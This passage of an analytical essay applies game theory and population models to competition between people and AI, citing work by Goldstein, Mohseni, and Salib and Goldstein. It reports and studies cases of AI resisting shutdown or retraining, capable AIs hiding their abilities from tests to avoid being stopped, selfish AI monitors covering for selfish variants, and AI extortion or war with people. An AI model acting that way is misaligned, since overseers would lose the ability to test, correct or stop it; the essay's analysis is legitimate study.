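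Here every strategy earns 1.2 against the residents, so the result depends on how invaders and residents each do against invaders. Against a hawk, another hawk earns −3, while a resident earns 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. Against a dove, another dove earns 2, while a resident earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. The residents do better in both cases, and the same holds against any other mixture.

Some games have an equilibrium that the population never reaches. In rock–paper–scissors, if a win adds 0.55 to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts 1, equal shares of the three strategies are an equilibrium, but the actual shares swing around it in ever wider cycles. To make a forecast, we therefore have to find the equilibrium and check whether the population moves towards it.

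### The same equations as competing species

In 1981 the Austrian mathematician Josef Hofbauer proved that the replicator equation with n strategies is equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra equations with n − 1 species. The proof counts every strategy relative to one of them. Let x₁ to xₙ be the shares of the strategies and let y₁ = x₁/xₙ, y₂ = x₂/xₙ and so on. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) applies the quotient rule of calculus to these ratios. The average payoff cancels, which leaves

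dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ × (payoff of strategy i − payoff of strategy n)

Each payoff is a weighted sum of the shares, and each share is a ratio times xₙ. If we divide out xₙ, which changes only the speed at which things happen, we get

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ(rᵢ + cᵢ₁y₁ + cᵢ₂y₂ + …)

These are the Lotka–Volterra equations. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, the growth rate rᵢ is aᵢₙ − aₙₙ, and the interaction cᵢⱼ is aᵢⱼ − aₙⱼ.

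In the Hawk–Dove game, let y be the number of hawks per dove. Its growth rate is 4 − 2 = 2 and its effect on itself is −3 − 0 = −3, so

dy/dt = y(2 − 3y)

This is the logistic equation with a carrying capacity of two hawks for every three doves, or 40 per cent hawks.

We can also model two competing species as a game. In the earlier example, people and machines both persist, with carrying capacities of 10 and 20 and competition coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5. The growth rates do not affect where the populations settle, so we can set both to 1. The equivalent game has three strategies.

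| | Against people | Against machines | Against the reference type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | −0.1 | −0.03 | 1 |
| **Machines** | −0.025 | −0.05 | 1 |
| **Reference type** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replicator equation settles at 20.2 per cent people, 75.6 per cent machines and 4.3 per cent of the reference type. Dividing the shares of people and machines by the reference share gives 4.7 and 17.6, the same numbers as before.

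The two subjects therefore share their mathematics, and a theorem about one holds for the other. Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, show that the translation preserves whether an equilibrium is stable and extend it to games with more than two players. They also prove that species that would each die out alone, and that all help one another, cannot coexist stably under the Lotka–Volterra equations. With two such species, small populations die out and large ones grow without limit. People and machines that came to depend on each other completely, as Butler imagined, would fit this description. However, the result depends on the equations including only interactions between pairs. Çelik and colleagues give an example with a stable equilibrium, in which help from several species at once brings diminishing returns.

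The equivalence does not show that species choose anything. The table above treats being a person and being a machine as strategies, but no person can switch to being a machine, and the reference type corresponds to nothing in the world. The equivalence also fails to preserve some properties of games. According to *Exclusion and multiplicity for stable communities in Lotka-Volterra systems* (2021), a rescaling that leaves the stability of a Lotka–Volterra equilibrium unchanged can stop a strategy from being evolutionarily stable in the corresponding game. Competition between two species is therefore not enough to make their rivalry a game in any useful sense.

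### When the rivals belong to separate populations

The stable mix of hawks and doves depends on animals of the same population meeting one another. People and machines are separate populations. Let x be the share of hawks among people and y the share among machines, and suppose that every contest is between a person and a machine. A person who fights expects −3y + 4(1 − y), and one who does not expects 2(1 − y). The difference is 2 − 5y, and the same calculation for machines gives 2 − 5x, so

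dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 5x)

Both sides are again in balance at 40 per cent hawks, but this balance is unstable. Suppose the machines' share rises to 42 per cent and the people's falls to 38. People now do better by yielding, so fewer of them fight. Machines then do better by fighting, so more of them do, and the gap widens until every machine fights and every person yields. A small change the other way would have left people with the resource.

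Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that no mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable in any game where the two contestants always have different roles. In a single population, hawks that become too common meet each other more often and do worse, which reduces their numbers. When people compete only against machines, extra hawks among the people don't meet each other, so this correction doesn't occur.

Which side ends up yielding depends on where they start, what is at stake and how fast each adapts.

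- With equal stakes and equal speeds, the side that starts with more hawks wins.
- A side that values the resource more is harder to push out. If it is worth 6 to people and 4 to machines, people keep fighting until 60 per cent of machines are hawks, while machines give way once 40 per cent of people are. If both sides start at 50 per cent, people win.
- A side that suffers less from fighting also has an advantage. An owner can restore a lost copy of a model from a backup, but nobody can restore a dead person. If losing a fight costs a machine 3 and the prize is worth 4, machines do best to fight whatever people do. People then end up yielding, unless going without the resource would be worse for them than the fight.
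- If both start with few hawks, the side that adapts faster becomes aggressive before the other can, and wins. If both start with many hawks, the faster side backs down before the other does, and loses.

We can use evolutionary games to test a prediction about people and AI. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, choose three games from a list of thirteen models in evolutionary game theory and apply them to people and AI without payoffs or equations. They conclude from Hawk–Dove that a dynamic balance in which neither side dominates is likely. They reason that if AI systems pursued their objectives without constraint, people would respond by regulating or disconnecting them, whereas restraint on both sides would allow cooperation.

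Their conclusion fits the game within one population but not the game between two. In the two-population version, the likely outcome is that one side always gets the resource. Restraint on both sides would not last, because each could earn 4 instead of 2 by switching to hawk. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof are right that the game favours limited conflict, since nobody fights when one side always yields. But the side that yields gets nothing, so the lack of fighting does not show a balance between the two sides.

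Their prediction could still hold in two cases. In the first, people and machines contest many separate resources, each with its own history. People might defend farmland while machines defend sites in the desert. This would be an example of the mutual respect for domains that Doreswamy and Horstmanshof mention. The game does not show that the domains would be of similar size, or that people would keep the ones they need to live.

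A mix of 40 per cent hawks on both sides can also be stable if each side competes mostly with its own kind. If individuals behave the same way towards everybody, and a share q of each side's contests is with its own members, people gain from fighting only when 2 − 5(qx + (1 − q)y) is positive, where x and y are the shares of hawks among people and machines. The mix is stable when q is more than one half, because an excess of hawks on one side then hurts that side more than the other. Most people still compete for housing and electricity mainly with other people, and data-centre companies compete for chips mainly with each other. But the balance would disappear if machines learned to behave one way towards machines and another towards people.

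### Repeated dealings and waiting contests

The other two games that Doreswamy and Horstmanshof discuss each need conditions of their own. The earlier game over a power line is a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides reserve spare capacity although each would earn more if neither did. If the two deal with each other every year, each can agree to hold back for as long as the other does. Breaking the agreement gains a player 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and costs it 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If w is the probability that they will still be dealing with each other in the following year, the expected number of later years is w/(1 − w). Keeping the agreement pays if

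w/(1 − w) ≥ 1, so w ≥ 1/2

Each side must also be able to see what the other did and to retaliate. An AI system that expected to escape retaliation soon, or a company that planned to leave the region, would have little reason to cooperate now. Even when all the conditions hold, it is an equilibrium for both sides to reserve every year. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof accept that repetition might lead to cooperation or to escalation, so the game does not predict which. They also cite an experiment in which two AI agents cooperated or competed depending on the circumstances, which is evidence about how machines deal with each other.

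In a war of attrition, two rivals both lose resources until one gives up and the other takes the prize. Suppose two developers want the same grid connection, worth $4 million, and each loses $1 million for every month of waiting. A rival could beat any fixed waiting time by waiting slightly longer, so the stable strategy within one population is to choose a waiting time at random. The average planned wait is four months, but the shorter of the two waits averages two months, so each developer loses $2 million on average. Each also has an even chance of winning the $4 million connection, so on average neither gains anything.

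This result requires that the losses from waiting build up steadily, that neither rival knows the other's limit, and that nothing visible distinguishes the two. People and machines do differ visibly, so by Selten's theorem random waiting is not evolutionarily stable, and one side will tend to give up at once. The side that loses less by waiting, relative to the value of the prize, is better placed to hold out. For example, a data-centre company that can wait a year for a grid connection can outlast a family that cannot wait a week for heating in winter. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof suggest that such contests might produce conventions for sharing, but in this game only one side can have the prize. Sharing requires a way to divide the resource and keep to the division, which is a matter for bargaining.

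### Contests in which effort buys a share

In many rivalries, competitors share the resource. Advertisers, musicians and video makers, for example, each get part of the available attention, and those who put in more effort get more. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed such contests in 1980. In a Tullock contest, each player's share of the prize (or its chance of winning it) equals its share of the total effort.

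Suppose a person and a machine compete for a prize of 4. A unit of effort costs the person 3 and the machine 1. Each adds effort until another unit would gain less than it costs, so their efforts end up in inverse proportion to their costs per unit. The machine therefore makes three times as much effort and gets three quarters of the prize. The person gets a quarter, worth 1, at a cost of 0.75, and keeps a profit of 0.25. In the auction between the smelter and the data centre, by contrast, the customer who could pay less got no power.

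If a second machine enters with the same costs as the first, the person drops out. The two machines each make 1 unit of effort, so the person's first unit would gain at most 4/2 = 2 and cost 3. Even in a contest for shares, a competitor with higher costs can end up with nothing when the others compete hard enough among themselves.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, use an extended Tullock contest to study whether AI will drive out human creators of online content. They cite Universal Music Group, which pulled its songs from TikTok in early 2024 and complained that AI recordings were diluting the money paid to musicians. In their model, each human creator chooses how much content to make, adjusted for quality. Making more content costs more, and some creators have lower costs than others. The audience's total attention grows with the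 amount of human content, but less than proportionally. Creators and the AI divide this attention in proportion to their output.

The AI is not a player in this model. Its output depends only on how much human content there is to train on:

AI output = α × (human output)^β

The parameter α measures how efficiently the AI uses its training data, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly its output responds to more data. If human output fell to zero, AI output would too. Yao and colleagues justify this assumption with studies in which models trained largely on AI-generated material got worse.

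They prove that the contest has exactly one equilibrium if AI output responds to additional human content at least as strongly as the audience's attention does. Creators reach it if they keep adjusting their output in any of several simple ways. In a large market with many creators, the AI can reduce total human output only by a limited factor, and much of this limit comes from the exponent β. With β = 0.6, their simulation's default, and α = 10, the AI makes about 160 units when people make 100, and people get 39 per cent of the attention. When people make 10,000 units, the AI makes about 2,500, and people get 80 per cent.

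Yao and colleagues also let each creator choose between making their own content and publishing AI content at no cost. With this choice, there may be no stable outcome. In their example, two creators compete on more than one topic. When one switches to AI, the other makes less content, which leaves the AI with worse training data. The first creator then goes back to working by hand, the second switches to AI, and the cycle repeats without end.

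With a single topic, an equilibrium provably exists if β and the corresponding exponent for attention add up to at least 1. At that equilibrium, the creators with the highest costs use AI and the most efficient ones do not. The simulations' default values, 0.6 and 0.1, do not meet this condition, so the proof does not cover them. The simulations still reached equilibria when creators switched strategies one at a time until none wanted to change.

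In the simulations, total human output and income both fell as the AI improved. When creators could switch to AI, more of them did so if the AI was stronger or if more creators competed for the same audience. Those who kept making their own content did better on average because they had fewer human rivals. In another simulation, with five topics that differed in popularity, creators at first concentrated on the popular topics, then moved towards niche ones once the AI was strong enough.

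The market can be in equilibrium when 95 out of 100 creators have stopped making their own content, so the conclusion that a stable equilibrium is possible is less encouraging than it may seem. Human output also persists in the simulations partly because the cost formula makes the first small piece of content almost free, so making a little is always profitable. In the example with two machines, the person's first unit cost 3, and the person dropped out. Real creators whose income no longer covers rent and food have to find other work, even if each video earns more than it cost to make.

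The model also leaves out the resources that AI needs. A company cannot increase its AI's output by buying more chips or electricity, because only human content raises it. If a company could do this, AI output would no longer be tied to human output, and the protection that people get in large markets would disappear. The dependence on human data protects people for as long as it lasts, as human repair does in Lo and Zhao's model.

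### Populations that choose how hard to fight

In the contest models, the number of players stays the same, while in the population models nobody chooses anything. Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Wars*, combine the two by adding a choice to the Lotka–Volterra equations. Two populations live on the same resources, and one of them decides how aggressively to attack the other. If u is the size of the attacking population and v the size of the defending one, both as fractions of the carrying capacity, then

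du/dt = u(1 − u − v) − acu

dv/dt = ρv(1 − u − v) − au

The attackers can change their level of aggression, a, at any time. They lose c of their own for each defender they eliminate, and ρ is the defenders' growth rate divided by the attackers'. Affili and colleagues had human wars in mind, but they also apply the equations to a software company that spreads viruses to damage a rival's operating system.

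If the aggression level a is zero, any mix of the two populations that fills the available room persists. Under any constant aggression, either the defenders or the attackers disappear, depending on the starting sizes, much as in the Hawk–Dove game between two populations. When ac is greater than 1, the attackers' losses exceed their highest possible growth, so they shrink throughout the war and can win only by eliminating the defenders quickly.

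If both populations grow equally fast, so that ρ = 1, the choice of strategy does not affect who wins. Subtracting c times the defenders' equation from the attackers' makes the terms for fighting cancel:

d(u − cv)/dt = (1 − u − v)(u − cv)

The sign of u − cv therefore never changes, so the attackers win if it starts positive and lose if it starts negative, however hard they fight. For example, attackers who lose two of their own for every defender they eliminate need to start with more than twice the defenders' numbers to win.

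The attackers' strategy can decide the outcome when one population grows faster than the other. Suppose the attackers grow five times as fast as the defenders (ρ = 0.2), losses are equal (c = 1), and the attackers start at 5 per cent of the carrying capacity and the defenders at 60 per cent. An all-out attack fails because the two sides lose equal numbers and the attackers run out first. By the formulas of Affili and colleagues, the attackers can still win, but only if they fight gently enough to grow into the unused capacity first and then replace their losses faster than the defenders do. If both populations grew at the same rate, the attackers would lose from this starting point whatever their strategy.

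The model suggests that if fast-growing machines ever fought people over a shared resource, slow pressure would be more dangerous than open war. It would also be harder to notice, because a forecast based on present numbers would favour people. This danger depends on the machines being able to multiply during the conflict, which at present requires factories that people run.

The model has two important limits. It assumes that a unit of each population uses the same amount of the resource, but it is not obvious what such units would be for people and machines. Also, only the attackers can make choices. The defenders cannot fight back harder, make a deal or cut off the attackers' supplies, although Texas has already paused grid connections. Analysing a conflict in which each side anticipates the other would require giving the defenders choices too.

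### Choosing a model

The right model depends on who can change their behaviour, and why. A population model is enough when behaviour is fixed, as when a data-centre company always runs as many copies as its electricity supply allows. It is also enough when anticipating rivals brings no advantage, as in the auction for power. Of the models considered here, only population models and that of Affili and colleagues allow the number of people to change. In the Hawk–Dove game, both populations stay the same size whoever wins, so the game cannot show whether the losing side dies out.

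Evolutionary games suit large populations whose members copy what works without anticipating the consequences. Suppose thousands of firms use AI agents to bid for computing time, and each firm copies the settings of whichever agents did best last month. Aggressive bidding would spread until it was no longer more profitable than other strategies, although no firm had planned this. Anyone using such a game to model people and machines should specify the payoffs and whether contests take place within one population or between two, and check that the equilibrium is stable. As the Hawk–Dove example shows, modeling two populations instead of one can reverse the prediction.

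The analysis has to treat parties as deliberate players when they are few, large and able to foresee each other's moves, such as a government, a utility and a handful of technology companies. One test is whether they would act differently if they read the model's forecast. Bacteria would not, and a firm that copies its neighbours probably would not, but a government that learned its citizens would end up yielding could change the law. Deliberate players can also work out how much a fight would harm them both, which gives them a reason to seek an agreement first.

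## Using bargaining theory to predict trade, division or conflict

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard bargaining model to ask when people and AI would divide a resource instead of fighting over it. Two parties want the same resources, and if they go to war, the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer to war any division that gives each of them more than 0.4, such as equal halves.

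Both sides can gain from a deal even if one is far stronger. If AI systems had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 0.72 of the pot from a war and people could expect 0.08. Any deal that gives people between 0.08 and 0.28 is better for both sides than fighting. The model therefore predicts peace, but people could end up with very little.

Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, while much stronger ones would have little reason to offer a deal because they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

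### When the sides disagree about who would win

Bargaining can fail if each side overrates its chances. Suppose a war would again destroy 20 per cent of the pot, and people put their chance of winning at 90 per cent while the AI systems put theirs at 50 per cent. People will not accept less than 0.72 of the pot, and the AI systems will not accept less than 0.4. These add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole pot.

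Goldstein gives several plausible reasons, though no measurements, to expect such disagreements. Tests of AI ability do not show the chance of winning a conflict, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. Some weapons would work against only one side, such as a virus that makes people ill but does not affect chips. Uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal, because both sides could be equally unsure. But people and AI may analyse the same evidence differently, both have a reason to bluff, and some people may assume that an AI could never resist them.

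He also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes kept to limits both could recognise, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's cities.

### How Nash bargaining sets the split

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides choose, from the range of possible deals, the one that maximises the product of their gains. Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus its disagreement point, which is what it gets if talks fail. When the two sides divide a fixed amount of money, each gets its disagreement point plus half of what remains after both disagreement points are subtracted. In the example with the stronger AI, the disagreement points are 0.72 and 0.08. War would destroy the remaining 0.2, so under the deal the AI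 gets 0.82 and people get 0.18.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the four assumptions that lead to this rule and no other:

- No other deal would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- The units used to measure each side's payoff make no difference.
- Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen does not change their choice.

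Players can reach Nash's solution without deliberately applying the formula. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) cites a result that rational players who take turns making offers end up there. Some economists replace the last of Nash's assumptions and get a different rule, in which each side gains in proportion to the most it could have gained.

The disagreement point can be lower than what a side had before it met the other. Suppose farmers in a dry valley earn $6 million a year from their wells. A data-centre company arrives and drills deeper wells. If the two cannot agree, the water table falls, and the farmers earn $2 million and the company $3 million. If they share the water carefully, they earn $9 million between them, which is $4 million more than without an agreement. Nash's rule splits this gain equally, so the farmers end up with $4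 million and the company with $5 million.

Both sides gain from signing, and the valley as a whole is richer than before the company came, but the farmers have still lost a third of their income.

### When people and AI can both gain

Mohseni builds this possibility into a model of people and AI. The two sides divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x. Their payoff rises with their share, but by less and less:

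people's payoff = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is how productive the resources are for people. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive for people, they get the same payoff when their share x satisfies 4x = 1, which is a quarter of the total.

The AI's output towards its own goal is its capability, κ, times its share of the resources. It produces this much only if people get enough resources to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ of that amount, where θ is the AI's independence, from 0 if it is entirely dependent on people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

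The AI also has a degree of care for people, α, between 0 and 1, which sets how much weight its choices give to people's payoff compared with its own goal. Care here means only what the AI reliably does, whether or not it feels anything.

Suppose the AI has no care. With all the resources and no help from people, it produces κθ. If it gives people a share x that is enough to sustain their work, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the exchange only if

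1 − x > θ, so x < 1 − θ

People need x to be more than 0.25, so both sides can gain only if the AI's independence is below 0.75. This assumes that 0.25 is enough to sustain human labour and institutions. If they needed 0.3, the limit would be 0.7. Capability cancels out of the condition, so a very capable AI that depends on people can still gain from trading with them.

| Independence of the AI | Largest share it would give people | People's payoff at that share, compared with before AI |
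|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 149 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 126 per cent |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 100 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 52 per cent |

People may get much less than the largest share. At an independence of 0.6, Nash's rule gives them about 0.32 if failed talks would leave them as well off as before AI. If failed talks would halve their former payoff, they get about 0.23, less than the quarter they need. Mohseni also lets one side have more bargaining power, for example because it is more patient or acts faster. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, people's share in the second case would fall to about 0.095, worth half of what they had before AI. This assumes that so small a share would still sustain their work.

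People also have leverage if they can harm the AI. If the AI neither needs people nor cares about them, they end up better off than before only if they could destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. Mohseni points out that this gets harder if the damage people can do grows more slowly than the AI's capability. For example, 25 units of damage is a quarter of an output of 100 but only a fortieth of an output of 1,000. A relationship based only on threats doesn't benefit both sides, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

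Competition between AI systems for human partners would help people, but only up to the largest share in the table, because no system would give people more than they add to its output. The same limit applies to gains from comparative advantage, which here would have to exceed a quarter of the AI's potential output.

People also have leverage only if the AI cannot replace them with other people. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one of his examples, the 5 per cent of the population who control the chips and their supply chain stay better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if its care is zero. The other 95 per cent need the AI's care to reach 0.81 to stay better off, even when its independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because he assumes that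 the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail.

### How much care an independent AI needs

Once the AI doesn't need people, it leaves them a share only because it cares about them. Leaving people the quarter they need costs the AI 0.25κ of its output and gives people a payoff of 0.63. The AI is willing to do this only if its care, α, satisfies

0.63α > 0.25κ(1 − α)

This is the minimum under any bargaining rule. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it must care somewhat more, because it will leave people the last part of the quarter only if that part alone is worth giving up.

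| Capability of the AI | Minimum care under any bargaining rule | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 |

A care of 0.9 means the AI values a unit of people's payoff nine times as much as a unit of its own output. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so only the trend towards 1 is meaningful.

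That trend depends on an assumption Mohseni calls insatiable goals: as AI becomes more capable, it always values additional resources more, without limit. If the AI's goal can be completed, the required care stops rising. It also stops rising if AI makes people's resources more productive as fast as its own capability grows, because people then need an ever smaller share. If s always equals κ, for example, the care needed in the last column never exceeds about 0.73. But he doubts that technology can keep reducing the land, food and energy people need.

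He tested how much this assumption matters by drawing 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. When the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, 42 per cent of the combinations needed a care of 0.9 or more, compared with none when it did not grow. Exchange alone was enough in 37 per cent of combinations in both cases. As with Lo and Zhao's random draws, these percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

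Two further results make the requirement stricter. An AI trained to improve a measurable stand-in for people's welfare, such as their satisfaction ratings, behaves as if it cared less about them than it appears to. And if people also value being able to correct the AI, it must care about them at least somewhat to accept correction, even if its goals are limited.

### Promises that a stronger AI could break

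Goldstein argues that a deal can also fail because one side is becoming stronger. Suppose there is one pot of resources this decade and an equal one next decade, and the winner of a war this decade gets both. A war destroys 10 per cent of each pot. People would have a 70 per cent chance of winning now, but only 10 per cent next decade. If they fight now, they can expect 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.26 pots.

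If people keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most all of this decade's pot, which is worth 1. Next decade the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from a war, so it would leave people at most 0.19. People would therefore get at most 1.19 in total, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 0.7 of the pot in both decades, because people would get 1.4 instead of 1.26 and the AI would get 0.6 instead of 0.54. But people have no reason to believe that the AI would keep the deal once it could expect 0.81 from breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

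A slower change would be less dangerous. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, they could still get up to 0.55 next decade, and the AI could easily offer them enough this decade to make peace worthwhile. Goldstein fears that AI power will grow in jumps instead, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AI systems may speed up AI research. He therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities increase. But some of the deals he has in mind would themselves shift power, since an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself become weaker relative to it.

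In Mohseni's version of the problem, people can stop the development of a more capable AI and keep the deal they have. They do this if they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. He proves that these wasteful halts would not happen if the AI could commit in advance to a later split. The commitment would have to be made while people can still halt development, because any later arrangement would reflect the AI's greater power.

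A moderately caring AI can make the problem worse, because its care improves the present deal and so gives people more to lose by going on. In his computed example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and its later independence and bargaining power vary from case to case. People halt wastefully in 65 per cent of these cases if the AI has no care, in 86 per cent if its care is 0.8, and in none once it reaches 0.998.

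People also have to know when to stop an AI. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI does better by hiding its abilities, as long as hiding has little downside for it and such systems are not too common. This includes a caring AI, if it values being allowed to continue. Concealment would then not be evidence of bad intentions, and tests would not reveal which systems are dangerous. Researchers have already got language models to deliberately underperform on tests.

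Computer programs may be able to make credible promises in a way that people cannot. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe earlier research showing that agents which can inspect one another can make commitments that depend on what the other has committed to, and that this can resolve prisoner's dilemmas. People's intentions cannot be inspected this way, so the method would probably help AI systems cooperate with one another before it helped them cooperate with people.

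### Sanctions against selfish variants

An agreement with a caring AI lasts only as long as caring AI remains common. Mohseni supposes that variants of AI multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant that gives people 0.25 of its resources keeps 0.75, while a selfish one keeps everything unless someone catches it. Selfish variants spread if their expected penalty is less than the share that caring variants give away. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and confiscate 40 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 0.2, so selfish variants take over. If they confiscate 60 per cent, the penalty is 0.3 and selfish variants die out.

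The result is less stable if AI systems do the monitoring, because selfish monitors do not report selfish variants. Suppose caring monitors catch 90 per cent of selfish variants and confiscate half of their resources. The expected penalty starts at 0.45 and falls as selfish variants become more common. Once more than 44 per cent of the population is selfish (1 − 0.25/0.45), the penalty is below 0.25 and selfish variants soon take over the whole population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

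He counts developers retiring a model and customers abandoning it as sanctions, so this result is compatible with Boudry's comparison of AI developers to dog breeders. The developers keep control only if an AI loses more by not caring than by caring.

One caring AI among several is not enough to protect people. Each AI that cares about people benefits when another AI helps them, so each would rather leave the giving to others. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls until it gives them no more than they had before AI.

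### Which results rest on assumptions

The 0.75 limit, the minimum degree of care and the size of the penalty needed all follow mathematically from the model, but they don't show that AI will become independent of people. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends on people less, gains bargaining power, suffers relatively less from anything people can do to it, and can hurt people more if talks fail.

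The independence assumption is plausible if robots learn to run the whole chip supply chain, which people now run. It would fail if the economy kept creating new tasks that only people can do. In that case, exchange could keep benefiting both sides indefinitely.

The assumption about what people can do to AI seems weaker. If people cut the power to a data centre, the AI running there produces nothing, however capable it is. People lose this leverage only if AI systems gain control of their own power supply or spread to places people cannot reach, so it matters who controls the power and the chips.

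Treating all people as one party and all AI systems as another is also a simplification. So is using Nash's rule, because the AI's output jumps when people get enough to keep working, which breaks one of the conditions for Nash's proof. But the 0.75 limit and the minimum degree of care do not depend on the rule. Mohseni also tried two other bargaining rules and found that an AI that barely needs people has to care almost perfectly under all three.

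### Legal rights as a route to trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses a game to defend its proposal to give AIs contract and property rights. It starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI's goals only partly match its own will want to replace or retrain it, and the AI can prevent this only by resisting. The table gives the game's payoffs, with people's listed first. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack.

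| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game over the power line, so both sides attack although both would gain from peace.

Giving the AI a right not to be shut down would not reliably solve this. Such a right transfers value from people to the AI, because people give up some of what they could gain by exploiting it. To keep the peace, the transfer must leave the AI with more than the 1,000 it gets from fighting, and people with more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. That is possible if exploitation yields 5,000 but not if it yields 3,999. People would also still have a reason to withdraw the right, so an AI would be unwise to rely on it.

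The rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages work differently, because trade makes both sides richer. A contract cannot secure peace directly, since nobody would be left to sue after a war, but it can secure many small exchanges, such as swapping computing time for the design of a new drug. Suppose this trade is worth 250 a year to each side, and each values a gain next year at 95 per cent of the same gain this year. The trade is then worth 250/0.05 = 5,000 to each side over time, and peace is worth 8,000, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack.

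In this example, attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each side also has to trust that the other will not strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights could make cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does. That would require changing the payoffs of both war and peace.

The gains from trade also have to last. With the same payoffs, peace is the better choice only if the trade is worth more than 100 a year. Mohseni objects that the gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as AI becomes independent. An AI that foresaw this would value the trade less from the start. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than many think, but they exclude the most capable systems from this argument. Their proposal is therefore most promising for the period in which AI can resist people but still needs them.

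### Less need, less reason to harm

An AI that no longer needs people may also have less reason to harm them. Barnett (2024) made this point in the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, his post supporting legal rights for AI. He compares people in such a future to today's hunter-gatherers, whom modern states could easily harm but who rarely interfere with anyone's plans.

Barnett anticipates the objection that people kill wild animals without meaning to when they clear forests. He replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate agreements and might enhance themselves to keep up. AI systems might also protect weaker agents because newer models could one day overtake them too. He expects people could at least retire comfortably.

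Steven Byrnes replied to Barnett in the same discussion that a peaceful agreement can amount to extortion. An AI could demand money for not releasing a deadly virus, and people would be better off paying. As AI systems grew stronger, they could demand more, until the only offer left was a painless death. Barnett thought that even extortion would leave people no worse off than if AI had never existed, because the economy as a whole would produce more. But higher total output doesn't guarantee that everyone's income holds up. In the dry valley, total income rose from $6 million to $9 million while the farmers' income fell.

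Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, people are no worse off when talks fail. But an AI that competes with people for resources, for example by outbidding them for land and energy, lowers what they would have without an agreement, even if it never considers harming them. Barnett's comparison has the same problem. Farmers and herders took over most of the land that hunter-gatherers once lived on because they wanted to use it, whether or not its inhabitants were a threat.

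## Checking the models against observed cases

Every model of people and machines so far has used invented numbers, so the next step is to compare the models with real population counts. The Lotka–Volterra equations have six adjustable parameters (two growth rates, two carrying capacities and two competition coefficients). We can therefore fit them closely to almost any pair of smooth curves, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence. To test the equations properly, we have to fit them to the early part of a record and use them to predict the rest. They have to predict both populations, rather than take the number of machines as given. Their predictions should also be more accurate than a simple forecast, such as one that assumes each population keeps changing at its latest rate.

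### Horses and tractors

American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, as Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of how the tractor spread. Horses away from farms, which competed mainly with cars and trucks, disappeared faster, falling from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

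The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of farm power with animal counts from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Csorba's counts end in 1958, so the 1960 animal figure also comes from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Tractor power (millions of horsepower) | Tractors' share of farm power |
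|---|---|---|---|
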